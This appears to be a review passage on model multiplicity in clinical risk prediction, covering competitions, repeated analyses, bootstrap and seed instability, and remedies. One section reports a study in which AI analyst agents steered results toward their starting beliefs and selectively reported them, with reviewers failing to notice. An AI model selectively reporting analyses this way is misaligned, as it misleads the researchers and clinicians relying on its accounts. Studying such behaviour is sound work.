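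The accuracy of the models varied much less than their inputs. Among models of benefit that reported it, the median AUROC in internal validation was 0.69, and the middle half ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. This combination of similar accuracy and different inputs is an example of model multiplicity. Jackevicius and colleagues applied the nine usable tools to an invented 55-year-old man with a history of smoking and a previous heart attack. The estimates of his cardiovascular risk under intensive treatment ranged from 0.05% to 13.1%. Clinicians had agreed that he should receive intensive treatment, but only four of the nine tools supported this. Three suggested that he would gain little or nothing, and two gave no recommendation.

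Some of that range may arise because the tools estimate slightly different things, such as risk over different periods. But a doctor who downloaded one tool would see only its estimate. Only two of the 29 submissions reported external validation, so there is little evidence about which estimate to trust.

### Similar accuracy, different patients

The EHR DREAM Challenge, which ran from September 2019 to February 2020, compared models across groups of patients. Teams had to predict which patients of the University of Washington's health system would die within 180 days of their last visit. They sent programs to the university, which trained and tested them on its own computers and returned only the scores, so the teams never saw the records. Of the 25 teams that produced working models, 15 reached the final test, on patients seen in 2019.

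Among models with similar overall accuracy, some were more accurate for white patients than for Black patients and others were the reverse, although all had learned from the same records. Every model was more accurate for women than for men. A hospital comparing two of these models by overall AUROC alone would not have known that they could favour different racial groups.

The rankings also changed over time. The team that led the earlier rounds, with an AUROC of 0.979, came tenth in the final test. The winner, which had given more weight to recent patients during training, scored 0.947. The university's records had changed sharply. Among patients with a recorded condition, 19.5% had a code for prostate cancer in 2018 and 1.5% in 2019, a drop far too large to reflect a change in the disease itself. All the data came from one health system, so the final test was temporal validation.

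A later covid-19 contest had a similar result. *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation* (2021) reports high overall accuracy, but limitations and bias that appeared only when the organisers examined subgroups and new patients.

### What the organisers decide

Competitions probably understate how much independent teams would differ in ordinary research, where each team also chooses its patients and defines the outcome. In the sepsis contest, the organisers defined when sepsis began and condensed each patient's measurements into hourly values. If their definition suited Boston better than the third system, every team had the same problem.

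The choice of score also affects what teams build. PhysioNet's 2026 contest, *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies*, asks teams to predict later cognitive impairment from a night's sleep recording. Older people are more likely to develop it, so an algorithm could score fairly well by estimating a patient's age. In June, PhysioNet (2026) introduced scores that take age into account, which gave teams that had been rewarded for detecting age a reason to look for something else in the recordings.

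Organisers seldom compare the concepts that algorithms rely on, but the DREAM organisers asked the top five teams for their models' most important inputs. Four could supply them, and the lists included age, blood pressure, heart rate and do-not-resuscitate orders. However, a shared input can have different effects in different models. The similarity measures in the sepsis contest covered only code and alarms.

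The organisers could test this directly, because they hold working copies of the programs. They could run every sepsis algorithm twice on the same patients, once with the original records and once with all lactate results deleted, and compare how much each algorithm's alarms changed. If most of the algorithms' alarms changed in the same way, they would have learned to rely on the same test. Repeating this at the third system would show whether that reliance contributed to the errors the algorithms shared there.

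## Repeated analyses: several analysts or methods on the same data

Teams in a competition who start from the same patients and outcome still differ in so many other ways that it is hard to tell why two algorithms disagree about a patient. Some researchers have instead repeated one analysis, changing only one part, such as who interprets the study's rules, which method fits the model, which patients are in the sample, or which random numbers the computer uses.

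### Nine readings of one paper

Before fitting a model, researchers have to turn a description such as "adults with diabetes and chronic lung disease" into rules that a computer can apply to records. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) tested how consistently experts do this. They asked nine teams to rebuild the patient group from a 2021 paper about people with both conditions who had started a GLP-1 drug for diabetes. The 54 participants had one day, and every team included someone who knew the software well and an epidemiologist or clinician. The teams used the same insurance database, software and ready-made lists of diagnosis and drug codes, so they could differ only in how they read the paper's rules.

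*OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge* (Ostropolets, 2022) compared nine teams' attempts to translate one paper's rules for selecting patients. The researchers and that paper's original author built a reference version with 6,196 patients, while the teams' versions had between 2,159 and 63,619. The median overlap with the reference, measured by the Jaccard index, was 9.4%, and the best team reached 35.4%. The median overlap between teams was similarly low, at 10.0%. Yet all nine teams were confident that they had translated the paper's rules.

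Much of the trouble came from ordinary sentences that could be read in more than one way. The paper required "at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters" with both diseases, shown by diagnoses or prescriptions. The versions differed on whether one visit had to show both diseases, whether a lung drug counted without a diagnosis, and whether the day treatment began counted. In the reference version, only 44,668 of the 570,664 people who had started a GLP-1 drug met the lung disease requirement. The largest group selected by any team exceeded 44,668 even after all the other exclusions, so that team almost certainly used a looser requirement.

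The nine cohorts (the groups of patients that researchers select for a study) had patients of similar ages but differed in how many had asthma or had taken metformin. Nobody fitted a prediction model to them, so the effect of these differences on predicted risks is unknown. The experiment also covered only one paper, which the researchers chose partly because it described its methods so fully. A vaguer paper could easily give worse results. A hospital that tests a published model has to do the same kind of translation, so a poor result could mean that it tested the model on the wrong patients.

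### Three analysts and one registry

Wallisch, Agibetov and colleagues (2021), in *The roles of predictors in cardiovascular risk models*, fixed the patients, the outcome and the 17 available inputs in advance and varied the modelling method. Their data came from 1,543,400 people who attended health checks in Austria. Three of the researchers independently built models to predict who would have a heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event within a year; 0.9% did. One used a form of logistic regression that lets risk follow a curve as an input rises. Another used neural networks, the simplest of which was equivalent to ordinary logistic regression. The third used gradient-boosted trees. Two colleagues then tested all the models on the third of the people whose data the analysts had not used for training.

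The AUROCs ranged only from 0.800 to 0.803, and the models ranked people in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.97. To see how each input affected the predictions, the researchers set everyone's cholesterol, for example, to the same value, averaged the predicted risks, and repeated this for other values.

In all the models, predicted risk rose steadily with age. For women aged 50 to 70, the three more flexible models predicted the lowest risk at middling cholesterol levels, a pattern that ordinary logistic regression can't represent without extra terms. Only the curved regression predicted a higher risk for women with very low blood glucose, and only the trees predicted a higher risk for women with a body mass index below 18. About 1.4% of the people in the test had an index below 18.5, so a model could be badly wrong about very thin people with almost no effect on its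 AUROC.

The models agreed much less when they were trained on less data. With a hundredth of the training records (about 10,300 people, roughly 98 of whom had an event), the two kinds of regression still gave similar predictions. But the correlation between the more complex neural network's predictions and those of the other models fell to between 0.65 and 0.84, and its cholesterol curves varied widely from one sample to the next. The simpler models were also more accurate at this size. Even this smallest sample was far larger than the 707 patients used to build the Istanbul models.

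The experiment probably understates how much separate teams would differ, because the three analysts were colleagues who received the same cleaned data. Each also used a different method, so the study can't separate the effect of the analyst from the effect of the method.

### Different methods, different risks

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 methods of predicting cardiovascular disease within ten years, using the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 English general practices. Nearly all the models used the same inputs as QRISK3, a score that British doctors use when deciding whether to offer a statin. The models had AUROCs of about 0.87. But for patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, the predicted risk ranged from 2.9% to 9.2% in a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and from 2.4% to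 7.2% in a neural network. Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 put above a threshold of 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below it with another model.

Part of this disagreement comes from a plain error. Several of the machine-learning methods treated the many people who left their doctor's practice before ten years were up as having stayed healthy. Suppose 100 people each have a 10% risk, spread evenly over the ten years, and half of them leave after five. About 5 of the 50 who stay will have an event, but only 2 or 3 of the 50 who leave will have one on record. A model that counts everyone else as healthy will estimate the risk at about 7.5% instead of 10%.

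That error makes risks too low but doesn't explain all the disagreement. When Li and colleagues used only patients with complete follow-up, the predicted risks changed in level but varied as much as before. Even the same algorithm gave different risks when the researchers ran it in different software packages, which offer different settings. The disagreement was greatest among high-risk patients, for whom the choice of treatment matters most. The AUROC reflects little of this disagreement, because most of the pairs it compares include a patient obviously at low risk.

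A smaller, more recent study concerns diagnosis, so it avoids the problem of people leaving. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) used five methods with the same six inputs to predict which of 6,087 patients with leg symptoms had a deep vein thrombosis. The AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, but one patient's estimated risk was 36% with logistic regression, 37% with a neural network and 3% with a random forest.

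The random forest was poorly calibrated, so a careful team might have rejected it. The comparison between ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression is more telling. Ridge regression shrinks the model's weights towards zero to prevent overfitting. Both models had an AUROC of 0.84. Doctors rule out a clot only when the predicted risk is below 2%, because a missed clot can kill. At that threshold, they would have ruled out a clot in about a quarter of the patients using the ordinary regression and in none using ridge regression. Shrinking the weights pulls every prediction towards the average, so even the lowest predicted risks stayed above 2%.

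Another of their comparisons is doubtful. They report that the neural network was well calibrated, but also that about 5% of the patients it placed below the 2% threshold had a clot. With a well-calibrated model, fewer than 2% of those patients would have had one, so the network's figures at this threshold may contain a mistake.

### Another sample of the same patients

Even one team using one method would have built a different model if chance had brought different patients to its hospital. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, call the collection of models that could have resulted a multiverse. A team can't go back and collect other patients, but it can imitate doing so with a method called bootstrapping:

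1. Build the model as usual and record its prediction for each patient.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the same patients, putting each one back after drawing it. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model from that sample, repeating every step of the original procedure, including any selection of inputs.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of each original patient.
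5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.
6. For each patient, measure how far the new predictions are from the original one.

If p is a patient's original risk and p₁ to p_B are the risks from B new models, the average difference is

instability = (|p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p| + … + |p_B − p|) / B

A patient with an original risk of 20% and new risks of 10%, 25% and 35% has an instability of (10 + 5 + 15)/3 = 10 percentage points.

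Riley and colleagues tried this on GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments with 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression with eight inputs to all the patients, and then to a random 500, of whom 35 had died:

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average instability | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
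| Largest instability for any patient | 2.7 points | 14 points |
| New risks for a patient originally given 20% | 15% to 25% | About 0% to 80% |

The model developed on 500 patients looks slightly better on AUROC alone. Its AUROC was also fairly stable, ranging from 0.77 to 0.82 across the bootstrap models, because errors for individual patients largely average out.

The small sample had about four deaths per input, below the minimum of seven in the researchers' own guideline for this problem. The Istanbul models had only three complications per input, so their risk predictions for individuals were probably unstable too.

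Instability does not always affect treatment. If doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%, it makes little difference whether a patient's prediction is 30% or 90%. But with the model built from 500 patients, some people whose original predicted risk was 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of a prediction below 10% from another version.

All the bootstrap models come from one set of patients and one procedure, so the method can't measure how much the predictions would change with another team's choices or another hospital's patients.

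### Another random seed

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, removed even the sampling. They trained a neural network 100 times on exactly the same patients, changing only the random seed. For comparison, they also trained it 100 times on different samples. They used simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. The table shows how widely the predicted risk varied for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, leaving out the most extreme 5% of predictions:

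| Spread in percentage points | New seed, 500 patients | New sample, 500 patients | New seed, 5,000 patients | New sample, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 26 | 0 | 8 |
| Small neural network | 11 | 39 | 7 | 13 |
| Larger neural network | 14 | 49 | 9 | 15 |

The models were almost equally accurate overall. Logistic regression has a single best set of weights, which the standard fitting method finds every time, so changing the random seed made no difference. A neural network has many sets of weights that fit about equally well, and the seed influences which one training reaches.

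With 500 patients, the effect of the seed was little more than a quarter as large as that of a new sample. With 5,000, it was more than half as large, because the extra patients reduced the effect of sampling much more than the effect of the seed. Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable, which is generous for 500 patients.

They found the same contrast between neural networks and logistic regression in the GUSTO-I patients. Predictions for these patients varied most at high risks, well above the 7% threshold for action, so many of the changes would not have altered a decision. A hospital that installs one finished network will also get the same answer for the same patient every time. The seed matters in practice when the supplier retrains the network, because a patient's predicted risk may then jump although nothing about the patient or the hospital has changed.

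### Why near-equal models exist

These results are all examples of model multiplicity. Miller and Blume define the set of competing models as every model whose average error on test patients is within some small margin ε of the best:

error of the model ≤ error of the best model + ε

This set can be large when inputs carry overlapping information. Suppose two blood tests, creatinine and urea, both rise when the kidneys fail. Let x₁ and x₂ be a patient's results, measured in standard deviations above average, and suppose their correlation is 0.8 and each is equally informative about the risk of death. Three teams could reasonably build these models:

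| Model | Sum s | Patient with x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = 1.5 | Patient with x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: creatinine only | −3 + 2x₁ | 50% | 50% |
| B: urea only | −3 + 2x₂ | 50% | 12% |
| C: both | −3 + x₁ + x₂ | 50% | 27% |

Models A and B have the same AUROC because the two tests are equally informative, and C's is only a little higher. All three models agree about patients whose two results match. But the difference x₁ − x₂ has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so if the results follow a bell curve, about one patient in nine has results at least one standard deviation apart. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 20% would treat the second patient in the table if using A or C, but not if using B.

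The models may also transfer differently. Dehydration tends to raise urea more than creatinine, so at a hospital where many patients arrive dehydrated, B's predicted risks would rise more than A's. No one could have predicted from their results at the first hospital which model would be right. Similar AUROCs are therefore weak evidence that two teams' models rely on the same concepts or will fail in the same places.

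The teams need to run both models on the same patients, especially those whose overlapping measurements disagree. Comparing the models' lists of inputs is not enough, because different inputs can represent the same concept, as they did in the SPRINT models.

### AI agents as analysts

Repeating an analysis with human teams is slow and expensive, but AI agents that write and run their own code make it cheap. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs about the answer. In one case, the agents used NHANES, the American survey that supplied CardioMeta's training data, to study whether coffee affects health. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents that started with a favourable view of coffee reported better effects than those that started with an unfavourable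 view. The two groups' results were almost the same after the first round. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose which result to report.

Reviewing the reports would not have revealed this. Across four questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics looked at 40 of them and passed 31 by majority vote, although they often disagreed.

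The agents' beliefs may have mattered so much partly because each agent had 100 results to choose from. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments on three non-clinical datasets, telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, much smaller than the effect of telling them to look for supporting results.

Both studies asked agents to estimate one overall effect, not to build a model that predicts each patient's risk. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) is closer to individual prediction, since its agent searches a patient's records to answer questions such as which kind of unit the patient will move to next. The agent's overall score barely changed over five runs, but it gave identical answers in all five for only about 30% to 75% of questions, depending on the test and how the researchers supplied the records. Some answers are lists, and a single different item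 counted as a disagreement. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also reports different analyses from runs with identical settings, though for only one task and one dataset.

The same low cost could help researchers measure multiplicity. An analysis by one of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 200 would cost about $340. A team could have agents build 200 versions of its prediction model and check whether the original model's predictions were typical. However, agents running on the same language model might make similar choices, so close agreement between them would not show that human teams would agree.

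### What the remedies leave unsolved

A larger sample is usually the most effective remedy for an unstable model. It made the three Austrian analysts' models nearly interchangeable and greatly reduced the instability in GUSTO-I. But it would not make models A and B converge, because their difference comes from a choice of input, not from chance. It would not have helped the nine teams either, because they already had a database with hundreds of thousands of eligible drug users. Many hospitals also can't get a larger sample without adding patients from elsewhere, who may differ from their own.

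Ostropolets and colleagues want researchers to share the code that selects their patients, written for a common data format, so that others don't have to interpret a written description. *The reliability of replications*, a social science experiment, suggests how much this can help. In it, 85 teams tried to reproduce the numbers in a published study. Teams randomly chosen to receive the original code matched 76.9% of the results to the second decimal place, while teams that received only a written description matched 48.1%. But shared code repeats the original team's choices without showing whether they were good ones, and it can't make a diagnosis code mean the same thing at two hospitals.

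Averaging several models makes predictions less dependent on any one of them. For the second patient in the kidney example, averaging A and B gives a risk of 31%. A doctor who sees only that figure cannot tell that one model estimated 50% and the other 12%. Riley and colleagues point out that random forests already average many trees and can still be unstable, because all the trees depend on the same limited sample. Averaging also keeps any error the models share, which is why voting helped so little in the sepsis competition.

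Developers can instead report a range for each patient's risk, as Riley, Collins and colleagues recommend in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025). Their example is CRASH, an online tool for people with brain injuries. For an invented 54-year-old, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 48% to 69%. Patients with unusual characteristics would get wider ranges, because the original data contained few people like them. Some patients told the researchers that they would want this information, though one noted that others might not, particularly if only one treatment is available. The range reflects only the limited number of patients used to build the model, so it would be just as narrow at a hospital whose patients had a very different risk.
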